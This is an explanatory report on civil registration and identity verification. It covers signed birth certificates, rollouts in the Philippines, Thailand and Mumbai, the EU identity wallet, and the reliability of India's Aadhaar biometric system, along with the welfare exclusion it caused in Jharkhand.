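The signing computer cannot check whether an entry is true. The Amroha thieves used stolen logins, and their certificates carried the village secretary's real signature. The table lists the frauds each check should stop, judging from how the checks work.

| Fraud | Signature check | Online lookup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered name or date | Catches it | Catches it |
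| Invented certificate with an unsigned QR code | Catches it | Catches it |
| Genuine code copied onto a false page | Catches it if the clerk compares the details | Catches it if the clerk compares the details |
| Certificate signed with a stolen key, with no register entry | Misses it | Catches it |
| False entry made by a bribed official or with a stolen login | Misses it | Misses it until officials cancel the entry |
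| Impostor with a genuine certificate | Misses it | Misses it, unless the registry has recorded the owner's death |

Measures against false entries must therefore come before the signature. Thailand tightened its rules in September 2026 to stop networks that obtain nationality for children by naming Thai men as their fathers. According to Xinhua's *Thailand tightens hospital birth records to curb nationality fraud* (2026), a hospital may now certify only that the birth took place there. Different officials must handle the medical certification, the data entry and the final approval, and staff must upload the record immediately so that nobody can change it later. Hospitals may not register births at district offices on a family's behalf. If staff doubt the father's identity, they should advise a DNA test at a state-accredited institute and leave the decision to the registrar.

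The health ministry also gave staff a list of warning signs, such as a foreign mother who cannot give basic details about the father, or a father who never appears. Some of these signs would also fit an honest family whose father works abroad. Splitting the work between three people is probably the stronger safeguard, because a corrupt employee needs accomplices and a stolen password gives access to only one step.

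The Hindi news site Prabhasakshi reported in August 2026 that a new provision in India requires an order from a first-class judicial magistrate to register a birth or death more than two years late, and that district officials can no longer approve these registrations.

### Old books, keys and old paper

A registry can sign only what it has in its database. Thailand has issued birth and death certificates since 1914, but its first central data-processing centre dates from 1985–87, according to *Digitizing demographic data in Thailand* (2019), a set of slides by the country's Department of Provincial Administration. Countries starting now have better computers, but they still have to enter handwritten records. Typing these records introduces errors. If 2 per cent of typed entries contain a wrong letter or date, 200 of every 10,000 honest applicants will fail a strict lookup. Typing also gives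 a dishonest typist the chance to add an entry that was never in the book. Keeping a scan of the page beside each typed entry makes both problems easier to detect.

The secret key needs more protection than any single record. Someone who steals it can sign any number of certificates at home for people who are not in the register. Registries can store the key in a device that signs documents but never reveals the key. They also have to decide how many keys to issue. Amroha district alone has 576 village councils, so giving each council's secretary a key would mean guarding 576 keys. One central key is easier to guard, but anyone with a secretary's password could then use the central computer to sign certificates. Either way, a registry will have to replace its keys from time to time and keep publishing the old public keys, because people may need a birth certificate eighty years after its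 issue.

Clerks need software that checks signatures and a reason to use it. Thairath's *Thai Children Under 18 Must Use Birth Certificate When Traveling Abroad* (2026) reports that, under a Thai rule publicised in August 2026, children leaving the country must show a birth certificate, and officers accept an original, a copy or an electronic photo. A photograph loses a watermark or raised seal but can preserve a signed QR code, so an officer could still check the photo with the right software, but would otherwise have to judge it by eye.

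The hardest rule to set is how to treat old paper certificates. Thailand's Department of Provincial Administration confirmed in January 2026 that lawfully issued birth certificates remain valid proof even if the owner has laminated them, according to Thairath's *Department of Provincial Administration Confirms Laminating Birth Certificates Is Allowed* (2026). Accepting old certificates is fair to their owners, but as long as an office accepts certificates without a digital signature, a forger can imitate one of those. If a country signed only the certificates of newborns from December 2026, the first people to hold one would turn 18 in December 2044. A registry can shorten the wait by reissuing old certificates with a signature, or by requiring a register check for any certificate without one.

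### Rollouts in 2026

The Philippines launched a fully online certificate for births, marriages and deaths on 25 February 2026. Manila Bulletin's *PSA rolls out 100% online civil registry certificates to speed up transactions* (2026) reported that it has the same legal force as paper. Applicants must pass an identity check through the national ID platform, including a test that a live person is in front of the camera. The check should make it harder to repeat the fraud of one British gang, which ordered dead babies' certificates online.

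According to PSAHelpline.ph's *PSA Launches E-Certificate Service to Modernize Civil Registry Document Submission and Verification* (2026), a clerk checks a certificate by scanning its QR code, which opens the official copy on the service's website for comparison. A clerk without a scanner can enter a reference number and an authorisation code there instead. PSAHelpline.ph, which the authority's contractor runs, describes the file as cryptographically secured, but the official copy stays on the portal for only 60 days. The announcement does not explain how a clerk would check a certificate the owner downloaded a year ago.

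Filipinos made 6 per cent of their certificate transactions online in 2019 and 27 to 30 per cent in 2026, the head of the country's statistics authority told BusinessWorld (*E-certificate rollout to boost civil registry transactions*, 2026), though most people still go to an outlet.

The Philippines is also changing how local offices record events, and is piloting an Electronic Civil Registration and Vital Statistics system (eCRVS). In January 2026 the city registry of Cagayan de Oro received a desktop computer, a fast scanner and a printer for the system, according to Cagayan de Oro City Government's *PSA X TURNS OVER EQUIPMENT TO CITY CIVIL REGISTRY* (2026). Daily Guardian's *PSA pilots electronic civil registration system in Victorias City* describes a similar launch in a smaller city.

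Thailand is starting with hospitals. Since 1 December 2026, private hospitals nationwide have had to file their birth attestations electronically so that officials can trace each one, according to the public broadcaster Thai PBS (2026). Parents therefore no longer handle a paper that could be forged. Thailand could build on the personal numbers it has assigned since 1984. Registering a birth already enrols eligible newborns in public health cover, according to the public health organisation Vital Strategies, so parents have a practical reason to register on time.

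Families in Mumbai, India, need QR-coded certificates for education and visas, and by July 2026 the city had such a backlog that it extended opening hours and assigned more staff, Free Press Journal reported. In August it opened counters in every ward office for corrections and for converting old certificates to the QR-coded format, and promised to issue new certificates within three working days.

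Governments that cannot afford to develop their own system can adapt OpenCRVS, a free, open-source package for registering births and deaths. They still have to type up the old books, protect the signing keys and equip the offices that check certificates.

| Place | What has become electronic | Latest reported stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philippines | Certificates for the public | In service since February 2026 |
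| Philippines | Recording by local registries (eCRVS) | Pilots in selected cities |
| Thailand | Birth attestations from private hospitals | Nationwide since 1 December 2026 |
| Mumbai | QR-coded certificates, including conversions | In service, with a backlog in July 2026 |
| European Union | Identity wallet | Law in force, national wallets due around the end of 2026 |

### The European identity wallet

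The European Union is developing a phone app for storing digitally signed statements from public bodies and other issuers. Its legal basis is eIDAS 2.0, the 2024 amendment of the EU's regulation on electronic identification. Under the regulation, accredited providers must be able to verify certain facts against official records at the user's request, including civil status and family composition, so the app could eventually replace marriage or birth certificates for some purposes. It could help most with foreign documents, because a clerk in Spain would not need to know what a Dutch certificate looks like if the software recognised the Dutch issuer's key.

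A paper certificate shows every detail to anyone who sees it, but a digital wallet can reveal one fact at a time. The issuer hashes each fact with its own random number and signs the list of hashes. The owner then shows a clerk one fact and its random number, and the clerk's software confirms that they match a hash on the signed list. Without the random numbers, anybody could hash all 36,525 dates in a century and find the one whose hash matched that of a hidden date of birth.

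The owner can still be traced if the wallet presents the same signed list every time, because two offices can compare records and recognise the same person. Sitouah, Esposito and Bruschi (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0*, reviewed 33 studies and found that privacy was a recurring concern. One study identifies this linking as a risk of the wallet and recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a statement, such as that they are over 18, without revealing the data behind it. Another warns that bodies with special access could trace the pseudonyms in the proposed design, which could expose whistleblowers.

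The wallet's signatures also depend on enrolment. At the highest of the regulation's three assurance levels, people must register in person, but an impostor who registered with somebody else's birth certificate would still get a wallet with valid signatures.

Only 15 member states had notified the EU of a national electronic identity scheme by 2020, six years after the original regulation. According to Sitouah and colleagues, Finland, Hungary, Greece and Ireland had still not finished developing or testing theirs in 2026.

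## How Aadhaar establishes identity and where it fails

A digital signature protects a certificate, but it can't show that the person carrying the certificate is the one it describes. Aadhaar, India's national ID number, identifies people by their biometrics instead. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the agency that issues the numbers, records a resident's fingerprints, irises and face and checks them against those of everyone already enrolled. It issued the first number in September 2010. By March 2026, nearly 1.34 billion people held a live number, according to TelecomTalk's *Aadhaar World's Largest Biometric ID System With 134 Crore Live Holders* (2026).

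UIDAI chose biometrics because it considered Indian identity documents unreliable. In its 2012 report, *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, it argued that American and British identity documents work only because the birth certificates behind them are reliable, and that this model fails in India. The report may overstate the reliability of American birth certificates, since American inspectors counted thousands of formats. But biometric matching does limit one use of AI-made documents. A man who already has an Aadhaar number cannot get a second with a forged school record, because the software checks for duplicates by comparing irises, not documents. He could still have used the forgery to register a false birth date with his first number.

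### From the enrolment centre to the number

Anyone who has lived in India for 182 of the past 365 days may enrol in Aadhaar, whether or not they are a citizen. The most detailed outside account of enrolment is *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), by the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the government's auditor. The operators who enrol people work for outside agencies, of which there were 436 in March 2021.

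The applicant gives a name, date of birth, gender and address, and shows documents to support them. UIDAI's *List of Supporting Document for Aadhaar Enrolment and Update* requires each document to be valid and belong to the applicant, and its details must pass the issuer's digital check if staff use one. Since July 2016 operators have scanned the originals. Before then UIDAI relied on a contractor to collect and store copies, and it could not tell the auditors how many Aadhaar numbers had no supporting documents.

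CAG describes two ways for people without papers to get an Aadhaar number. In one, an introducer who has an Aadhaar number vouches for the applicant. In the other, the head of the family gives their own number and proof of the relationship. A child under five is enrolled using a parent's number and a photograph, without fingerprints or iris scans.

Everyone else gives ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a photograph. In UIDAI's 2010 trial in rural areas, this took just over three minutes on average. Worn or injured fingers sometimes don't scan well, so after four failed attempts the operator could make the software accept a poor image. UIDAI allowed this because the law entitles every resident to a number, but the resulting record is harder to match later.

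The operator's computer encrypts the file and sends it to UIDAI's central database, where the application goes through these steps:

1. Staff check the quality of the data.
2. Software compares the name, birth date and other details with existing records.
3. One of three commercial systems searches the database for the same biometrics.
4. If it finds a match, a second system checks the result, and a person reviews it before UIDAI rejects anyone.
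5. If the applicant is new, UIDAI generates a random twelve-digit number and posts it to them.

State governments also verify adults who enrol for the first time. This has created a new reason to lie about age, and UIDAI now looks for adults who posed as minors to avoid the check.

### What deduplication leaves untested

Deduplication checks only whether the applicant's biometrics are already in the database. Suppose a man who has never enrolled presents a forged school record in the name of Ravi Kumar, born in 2005. The search finds no match, and he receives a genuine Aadhaar number under the false name and age he chose. If he returns a year later as Suresh Yadav, the search should match him to his first enrolment, which makes a second identity hard to obtain.

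CAG found that applicants only ticked a box to declare that they met the 182-day residence rule, and that UIDAI had no procedure for checking this. UIDAI replied that a declaration together with the prescribed documents was the only practical test. So an Aadhaar number is not proof that its holder was entitled to enrol.

### Why false matches grow with the database

Each new applicant faces a comparison with every stored record, and each comparison carries a tiny chance that two different people will look alike. If f is that chance and N the number of people enrolled, the chance that a new person matches at least one stranger is

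1 − (1 − f)^N

The term (1 − f)^N is the chance that none of the N comparisons produces a false match, assuming the comparisons are independent. When N × f is small, the whole expression is close to N × f, so doubling the database roughly doubles the chance of a false match.

In 2011, with 84 million people enrolled, UIDAI found that 0.0577 per cent of new people falsely matched somebody already in the database. In *Biometric identification*, Mathews divides that rate by 84 million to get an f of about 6.9 × 10⁻¹², or seven false matches per trillion comparisons. The table applies that f to larger databases.

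| People enrolled | Chance of a false match | False matches per million new enrolments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 84 million | 0.058% | 580 |
| 500 million | 0.34% | 3,400 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.82% | 8,200 |
| 1.55 billion | 1.06% | 10,600 |

A match also becomes weaker evidence of fraud as the database grows. Mathews used UIDAI's estimate that about 0.5 per cent of enrolments were repeat attempts. He calculated that 6 per cent of matches would be mistaken among the first 100 million people enrolled, and 61 per cent among the last 100 million of a population of 1.2 billion.

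Mathews (2016), in *Flaws in the UIDAI Process*, concluded that one Indian in 121 would have biometrics that match somebody else's, and called this far too high. UIDAI replied in *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016) that he had made serious mathematical errors and that the problem did not exist. It objected to his projecting from a single measurement, and said that staff resolve false matches by hand, so nobody loses a number because of one. Prakash (2016), Mathews's colleague at the Centre for Internet and Society in India, defended the calculation. He pointed out that UIDAI itself had written that the false-match rate grows linearly with the size of the database, as Mathews recalled in *A request for specifics*.

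According to the audit, UIDAI had issued 1.12 billion numbers to people with biometrics by March 2019, about 8.9 million of them after manual review. Mathews's method predicts about 4.3 million false matches by that point. The manual cases may include files that the software rejected for other reasons, but manual review was certainly not rare. The figures also support UIDAI's main defence, since those 8.9 million people did get their numbers.

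The workload is manageable now because few people are left to enrol. UIDAI issued about 22 million numbers in 2019–20, roughly 61,000 a day. A rate of 0.82 per cent would produce at most 500 false matches a day, fewer than UIDAI expected in 2012, when a million people were enrolling daily.

### Missed duplicates

The software can also miss a person who has enrolled before. UIDAI reported in 2012 that the software missed 0.035 per cent of duplicates. If 0.5 per cent of 1.2 billion enrolments were repeat attempts, about 2,100 people would end up with two numbers. UIDAI predicted "only a few thousand". By November 2019 it had cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicates, more than 200 times the 2,100 estimate.

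One likely reason is that the test was too easy. Nadhamuni, then UIDAI's head of technology, said in a presentation that the duplicates in the test seemed to have better images than the population as a whole. UIDAI also told the auditors that accuracy falls for people with poor biometrics. Some duplicates may come from children who enrolled without biometrics and enrolled again when they were older.

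The 475,000 duplicates are only about one in 2,600 of all the numbers issued, but they include only those that somebody found. Over five years, residents reported 5,388 cases to the Bengaluru regional office alone that UIDAI's automatic clean-up should already have removed. The auditors could not see the records of the other regional offices, and headquarters had no figures for each region. In Bengaluru, the auditors also found reports of different people holding numbers with the same biometrics.

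*Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search* (Koner, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest accuracy figures, for a search system that UIDAI is developing to work alongside or replace the commercial ones. The system combines all ten fingers, both irises and the face. Against 20 million records, it falsely matched 35 of 34,812 new people (0.1 per cent) and missed 18 of 37,835 known duplicates (0.05 per cent).

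They then enlarged the database while holding false matches at 0.1 per cent, which required a closer resemblance to declare a match. The share of duplicates missed rose from 0.15 per cent with 1 million records to 1.2 per cent with 100 million and 4 per cent with 220 million. Allowing 0.5 per cent false matches reduced the share missed at 220 million to 0.3 per cent.

Suppose 10 million people apply and 50,000 of them already have a number. The strict setting misses 2,000 duplicates and sends about 10,000 honest people to manual review. The looser one misses 150 but sends about 50,000. Every setting involves this trade-off. The full database of 1.55 billion records is seven times larger than the largest one tested, and Koner and colleagues say that reaching that scale will take significant innovations.

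Their results need some caution. Most of the team work for UIDAI, and Anil Jain of Michigan State University advised on the original design. They tested only adults, and they report miss rates from 0.01 to 0.28 per cent for what appears to be the same setting (20 million records with 0.1 per cent false matches). Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because the Aadhaar Act bars UIDAI from sharing biometric data.

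### Authentication

Once someone has an Aadhaar number, a bank or ration shop can ask UIDAI whether the person present is its holder. The bank or shop sends the number with a name, a one-time code or a biometric, and UIDAI answers yes or no. In a fuller version of this check, UIDAI returns the holder's details with a digital signature. UIDAI handles around 100 million requests a day and is preparing for up to 300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

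This check compares one person with one record, so the size of the database doesn't matter and f can be much higher. In Koner and colleagues' tests, the threshold allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons. An enrolment search at that setting would match each new applicant to about 155,000 strangers.

| Method | Genuine holders rejected in tests | What a "yes" shows | How someone else could pass |
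| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name and other details | Not tested | The details match the record | Read them off the card |
| One-time code | Not tested | Somebody can read messages sent to the holder's phone or email | Hold the phone |
| One fingerprint | 3% | The finger resembles the enrolled one | Use a cast of the holder's finger |
| One iris | 3.15% | The eye resembles the enrolled one | Use a printed iris or patterned lens |
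| Face | 0.5% | The face resembles the enrolled one | Replay a photograph or video |

Results in the field are worse than in the tests. UIDAI told the auditors that 74 to 76 per cent of fingerprint transactions succeeded in 2019–20, up from 70 to 72 per cent three years earlier, but gave them no evidence for the improvement. Each failed attempt counts, so a woman who succeeds on her third try adds two failures. In 2018 UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court that 12 per cent of authentications for government services failed, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*. Some people whose authentication failed went without food or pensions they were entitled to.

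A successful Aadhaar authentication confirms only that the person is the one who enrolled under that number. If someone enrolled with an invented birth date, their fingerprint will match their number for life, but authentication will not correct the date.

### Forged fingers and dishonest operators

The best way to defeat deduplication is to enrol with biometrics that don't match anyone in the database. Koner and colleagues list the attempts that UIDAI has to guard against, including toe prints, prints from the middle joints of fingers, and sets of fingerprints taken from several people. Mixed sets work because the software looks for one person who resembles the whole set, and no such person exists. Someone who succeeds gets a new identity with its own welfare payments.

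To fool fingerprint authentication, a forger needs a copy of one particular person's finger. UIDAI trains its detectors on fakes made from silicone, latex, wax, wood glue, Fevicol (an Indian brand of adhesive) and other materials that staff have found in use. In field tests, its fingerprint detector missed 0.5 per cent of fakes (the APCER) and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of live fingers (the BPCER). Its detector for fake faces did equally well on UIDAI's own data. These results are far better than any software achieved on AI-made identity cards, but UIDAI ran the tests itself, and a detector trained on known materials may do worse on a new one.

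Operators are a separate weakness because they control what the scanner records. Nadhamuni's presentation mentions operators' own biometrics turning up among suspected duplicates, which could happen if an operator scanned their own finger for a customer with poor prints or for an invented customer. The Mumbai shops accused of selling forged papers also had a machine for updating Aadhaar cards. UIDAI's current rules provide for legal action against operators who collude in false enrolments.

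Young children offer the easiest route to a false identity. By March 2019 about 115 million numbers, one in eleven, belonged to people who had enrolled under the age of five without fingerprints or iris scans. UIDAI considered duplicates among them very unlikely, but later accepted that checking for duplicates by name and photograph may be less robust. Under its regulations, UIDAI deactivates the number of a child who has not given biometrics within two years of turning five, so an invented child could keep one until the age of seven. By November 2019 it had deactivated about 4.1 million numbers for this reason, many of which presumably belonged to real children whose parents missed the deadline.

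CAG recommended tougher contracts with the companies that supply the matching systems. It also criticised UIDAI for waiving penalties against them, which CAG said signalled that poor biometrics were acceptable. But forced capture produces some of those poor records, and banning it would shut out manual workers with worn fingers. Iris scans let these workers enrol another way, and UIDAI has been encouraging offices to buy the more expensive scanners.

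### Leaked details

In January 2018 The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that one of its journalists had paid 500 rupees for a login that showed the details behind any Aadhaar number. As with the birth registers in Amroha, a working login was enough. UIDAI denied that biometrics had leaked. Names and numbers alone do not let a thief pass a fingerprint check, but they are all a forger needs to make a convincing counterfeit card.

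In *Is India's Aadhaar System Really Hack-Proof*, the security researcher Troy Hunt objected more to UIDAI's confidence than to any one flaw. He argued that no system is simply secure or insecure, and that every one has weak points a determined attacker can find. The auditors could not settle how secure Aadhaar is because UIDAI did not give them its information security files. They found, however, that UIDAI had not independently verified the equipment of any organisation that applied to use its authentication service.

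Aadhaar holders can protect themselves to some extent by locking their biometrics, so that nobody can authenticate with them, and by giving out a temporary sixteen-digit number in place of their Aadhaar number. These options matter because people can't replace a stolen fingerprint as they would a password.

### Numbers that outlive their holders

After an Aadhaar holder dies, a relative who keeps their phone can still receive authentication codes, even though fingerprint checks are no longer possible. UIDAI therefore has to deactivate dead people's numbers, but it relies on death registration, which is incomplete and so also leaves their birth certificates usable. In November 2025, UIDAI announced that it had deactivated more than 20 million of these numbers.

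Koner and colleagues explain that UIDAI still keeps the biometrics of dead people because death registrations are difficult to verify. This partly explains why there are 1.55 billion records for 1.34 billion live holders. Deleting these records would make the search easier, but a living person wrongly recorded as dead would then have nothing to match. In July 2025 UIDAI published a procedure for restoring the numbers of people reported dead, listed among its *Circulars, Memorandums & Notification*. A man in Lal Bihari's position should now be able to show with a fingerprint that he is the person in the record, which Lal Bihari could not do with papers in 1976.

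### What Aadhaar saves

Supporters credit Aadhaar with giving an ID to people who had none and with removing invented beneficiaries from welfare lists. The CAG recorded 1.29 billion Aadhaar numbers issued by March 2021, about 94 per cent of the projected population, but did not count how many of those people had previously lacked papers.

The savings are much harder to establish. In 2017 Nandan Nilekani, UIDAI's first chairman, cited a government figure of around 490 billion rupees, which a response published in The News Minute called highly contested. UIDAI had spent about 129 billion rupees by March 2021, so the claimed savings would have covered its costs if a little over a quarter of them were real. That comparison leaves out what ration shops, banks and beneficiaries spent on using the system.

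Cooking gas subsidies show how such a figure can be wrong. The government began paying them into bank accounts, many of them linked to Aadhaar, and its subsidy bill fell sharply. The same national auditor examined the scheme in 2016 and attributed more than nine-tenths of the fall to lower subsidy rates, which fell with the price of oil, and the rest to people buying fewer subsidised cylinders.

A count of deleted names has a different flaw, because it can include real families. Suppose a state strikes off 100 ration cards worth 10,000 rupees a year each and reports a saving of 1 million rupees. If 30 of the cards belonged to real families who had failed to link their numbers, only 700,000 rupees of that saving came from stopping fraud. The other 300,000 is food the families should have received. Some of the invented names might also have been removed in an ordinary check of the lists. A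 fingerprint shows that a customer came to the shop, but not that the dealer handed over the full ration.

A reliable estimate would require following up a random sample of the deleted names, counting how many belong to real people, and comparing the deletions with those in similar districts that did not use Aadhaar.

### Back to the birth certificate

UIDAI set out to avoid depending on birth certificates, but its rules now rely on them. UIDAI's *SOP for DOB update* (2025), issued on 24 December 2025, describes the birth certificate as the legal proof of a date of birth and requires one to enrol any child under five. Someone who has used a birth certificate can change the date only with a corrected version that has the same registration number and comes from the same registrar. This stops people from changing the date by obtaining a second, late registration with a more convenient one. UIDAI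 deactivates the Aadhaar number of anyone who used a forged document and restores it only if they submit an affidavit and a genuine birth certificate, which must be verifiable online wherever the registrar offers that.

The Registration of Births and Deaths (Amendment) Act, 2023, in force since 1 October 2023, makes the birth certificate the proof of date and place of birth for everyone born on or after that date, for purposes including school admission, passports, voter lists, government jobs and Aadhaar itself. The act also requires registrars to record the parents' Aadhaar numbers, if they have them.

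Aadhaar and the birth register now depend on each other. Aadhaar enrolment for a baby takes no fingerprints and relies on the birth register, so it can be no more reliable than the register entry. Until officials blacklisted the Amroha certificates, a parent could have used one to enrol an invented child. Recording the parents' Aadhaar numbers helps investigators link false births to real adults, but someone using a stolen login can enter anybody's number.

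People whose births were never registered can struggle to correct the birth date on their Aadhaar record. In a case before the Delhi High Court (2026), a woman with no birth certificate offered a primary school certificate to correct hers. UIDAI had agreed to make the change if she produced a certificate from the municipal corporation, which had no record of her birth.

### Proof of identity, but not of age or citizenship

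UIDAI said in April 2026 that Aadhaar confirms only that the holder is the person who enrolled. It does not prove a date of birth, because the birth dates in UIDAI's records come from applicants' documents or their own declarations, according to Business Today's *UIDAI shares big update* (2026). UIDAI had written to that effect on 31 October 2025, but the state of Uttar Pradesh later had to remind its departments because some still accepted the card as proof of birth, according to Oneindia's *UP Govt Directs All Departments Not To Accept Aadhaar As Proof*.

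The courts have taken a similar position on citizenship, mostly in disputes over the voter list in the state of Bihar. South First's *Supreme Court orders ECI to include Aadhaar as 12th document* (2025) reported that on 8 September 2025 the Supreme Court told the Election Commission to accept Aadhaar as a twelfth document for proving identity, but not citizenship. The court allowed officials to check that each card was genuine.

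In January 2026 a petitioner argued that Aadhaar was unreliable because private centres issue it. The judges rejected this, noting that private agencies now perform several public functions, according to LatestLaws' *SC clarifies Aadhaar can be used for Voter Verification, not citizenship* (2026). Their answer settles whether officials may accept the card but does not address how often those centres make mistakes, which was the auditors' concern.

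The Hitavada's *SC upholds EC's power for SIR* reported that the court's final judgment on 27 May 2026 upheld the revision of the voter list and repeated that Aadhaar does not prove citizenship. The court was unlikely to rule otherwise on citizenship, since foreigners who live in India may enrol in Aadhaar.

In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled four to one that the government could require Aadhaar for welfare benefits but not for school examinations, bank accounts or mobile phones. It also ruled that nobody should lose a benefit because authentication had failed. Parliament later allowed banks and phone companies to accept Aadhaar from customers who volunteer it.

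The rules for government certificates remain unsettled. On 14 May 2026 UIDAI withdrew its 2022 guidance on how the welfare provision applies to them, but on 2 June *Circular 6 of 2026* (2026) cancelled the withdrawal as if it had never happened. Delhi's government has chosen the voluntary approach for its new citizen data platform. Hindustan Times' *Delhi government allows voter ID, driving licence for citizen services* (2026) reported on 16 November that the government must tell people they can use other identification, and that it accepts voter cards and driving licences.

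## Who is shut out when proof of identity is tightened

A person whose fingerprint scan fails may be delayed by a few seconds or may lose a month's food. UIDAI's authentication logs record both as the same event, so they can't be used to count the people who went without something they were owed.

An exclusion error occurs when an entitled person is refused because their proof is missing, mismatched or unreadable. An inclusion error occurs when someone who is not entitled is accepted. These errors resemble the BPCER and APCER of document detectors, but they are counted per person rather than per document. A woman turned away because the connection failed is therefore an exclusion error, even if her certificate passes every test.

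The two rates need different denominators:

exclusion error rate = entitled people refused ÷ all entitled people

inclusion error rate = unentitled people accepted ÷ all unentitled people who applied

Officials often divide the number of frauds accepted by something other than the number who applied, such as everyone on the benefit roll. A programme can then report that only 1 per cent of its recipients are frauds even if it accepts every fraud who applies.

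### A million claims

Suppose 1 million people claim a benefit and 2 per cent of the claims are fraudulent. A new identity check stops half of the fraud and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of honest people. It stops 10,000 fraudulent claims and refuses 9,800 honest people. These figures are illustrative, as are those in the table's other two rows, which change only the share of fraud.

| Share of claims that are false | False claims stopped | True claims refused |
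| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 2,500 | 9,950 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| 5% | 25,000 | 9,500 |

The check stops more false claims than it refuses true ones only if the share of fraud is above

r ÷ (s + r)

where r is the share of honest people it refuses and s the share of fraud it stops. Here that is 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or just under 2 per cent. If refusing a hungry family is three times as bad as feeding a fraudster, r counts three times and the threshold rises to 5.7 per cent.

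Offices rarely know the share of fraud in advance, but they can reduce r. If staff correct nine in ten wrongful refusals on the same day, the number of honest people refused in the 2 per cent case falls from 9,800 to 980, as long as fraudsters can't persuade the same staff to accept them.

### Finding the people who went without

An office's own records are a poor source for measuring exclusion. The identity-checking machine in a ration shop logs the people who tried to use it, but not those who have stopped coming, and a list of current beneficiaries omits everyone whom officials have struck off. Researchers therefore survey households and compare what each was entitled to with what it received.

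Finding the cause is harder. In *Aadhaar Failures* (2019), the economist Khera gives examples of officials who could not explain a failed link because they did not know what the error codes meant, so their clients were unlikely to be able to explain it to an interviewer. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, had trouble deciding in its own research whether "exclusion" meant inconvenience, delay or getting nothing at all.

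People also miss out for reasons that have nothing to do with identity, such as a dealer running out of grain. To learn how many more people an identity check shuts out, researchers need to compare places that have the check with similar places that don't.

Measuring inclusion errors also requires visits. Investigators can take a random sample of the claims an office accepted and check whether each person exists and qualifies. For food rations, a second method is to subtract the grain that households say they received from the grain the government sent. The difference, called leakage, includes grain claimed for invented people and grain that a dealer kept back from real ones.

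### The Jharkhand experiment

The strongest evidence on Aadhaar comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Families there buy cheap grain from local dealers through the Public Distribution System, which covers about 800 million people nationwide. Starting in 2016, the state put a fingerprint reader in each ration shop. Customers had to link an Aadhaar number to their ration card, a step officials call seeding, and then scan a finger at every purchase.

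The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar persuaded the state to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts received the system. 87 got it early, and the other 45 served as the comparison until May 2017. The sample represented 15.1 million people. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, their 2020 reply to critics, summarises the results for the fingerprint requirement alone. Leakage did not fall. Exclusion rose by 2.4 per cent, mostly among households that had not linked their cards when the system arrived, and customers made more wasted trips to the shop. Households with unlinked cards lost about a tenth of the value of their rations.

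In July 2017 the state began using the fingerprint records to decide how much grain to send. If the records showed that a dealer still had last month's grain, the state sent less. This was sensible in principle, but the state also counted grain left over from before July. By the end of June the average dealer in the early areas had, on paper, more than 7.7 tonnes of grain left, roughly a month's supply, though many dealers had already sold it on the market.

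Of the grain the state held back in the first month, 66 per cent would otherwise have been lost to leakage and 34 per cent would have gone to families as rations. Over the policy's four months, the split was close to even. In July alone, an extra 1.6 million people in the early areas, 13 per cent of beneficiaries there, received nothing. The state suspended the policy because of complaints from dealers and customers and did not bring it back until August 2018. In the journal version, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

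### What the villagers said

Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and colleagues surveyed 890 randomly chosen households in 32 Jharkhand villages in June 2017 and concluded that the system had brought "pain without gain". The experiment supported that conclusion for the fingerprint stage.

Their explanation is that dealers in Jharkhand mostly cheated by handing over short rations, say 23 kilograms instead of 25, while the machines could catch only invented or impersonated customers. Such customers were rare, and by the experimenters' own data at most 3 per cent of ration cards were fake. *Aadhaar or else* (Drèze, 2017) reports that the average cut in rations was about 7 per cent both before and after the machines arrived.

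The machines also gave dealers something new to exploit. In the village of Beltoli, 25 people testified that their dealer told them only the family members with linked numbers could have grain. He gave out about 60 per cent of the ration but recorded that he had given out all of it.

The two teams still disagree about the second stage. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi regard the fall in leakage as a one-off recovery of grain that dealers had already stolen, and say the fall faded within three months. They also objected that Muralidharan and colleagues, in newspaper summaries, presented this result as if it came from the randomised part of the study, when it came from comparing the months before and after July 2017. Muralidharan and colleagues accepted that they should have drawn the distinction.

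They defended the finding with two further pieces of evidence. Sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not adjust, showed no similar drop. Dealers in the early areas also expected a ration licence to fetch a 72 per cent smaller bribe in future, which suggests they expected to steal less. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that if every dealer had started from zero, leakage would have fallen without significant harm to families.

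The fall in leakage looks real, but it is unknown whether it would have lasted, because the team stopped measuring before the policy came back. The estimate for a clean start is also for something Jharkhand never tried. But the teams agree that the fingerprint requirement alone saved nothing and caused some families to lose their food. Other offices considering an identity check for a system with few impostors should give that finding more weight than the rest of the dispute.

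### Why the figures run from 1 to 20 per cent

The largest survey is *State of Aadhaar* (Totapally, Sonderegger and colleagues, 2019), by the consultancy Dalberg. Interviewers spoke to 147,868 households across India and held longer interviews with another 19,209. The survey found that 0.8 per cent of people had lost a key welfare service for a reason connected with Aadhaar, and 3.3 per cent had lost one for other reasons.

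The Week's *Aadhaar leads to exclusion, denial of benefits* (2018) reported on an earlier survey of ration users in three rural areas by the research firm IDinsight. Aadhaar problems excluded 0.8 per cent in Andhra Pradesh and West Bengal and 2.2 per cent in Rajasthan, about 2 million people a month. Some of the figures from Jharkhand are much higher, but they measure something different.

| Evidence | Figure | What it counts |
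| --- | --- | --- |
| IDinsight survey, 2017–18 | 0.8–2.2% | Ration users in three states excluded for Aadhaar reasons |
| Totapally and colleagues, 2019 | 0.8% | People across India who lost a welfare service they once had |
| Totapally and colleagues, 2019 | 1.5% | Ration users whose biometrics failed and who left with nothing last time |
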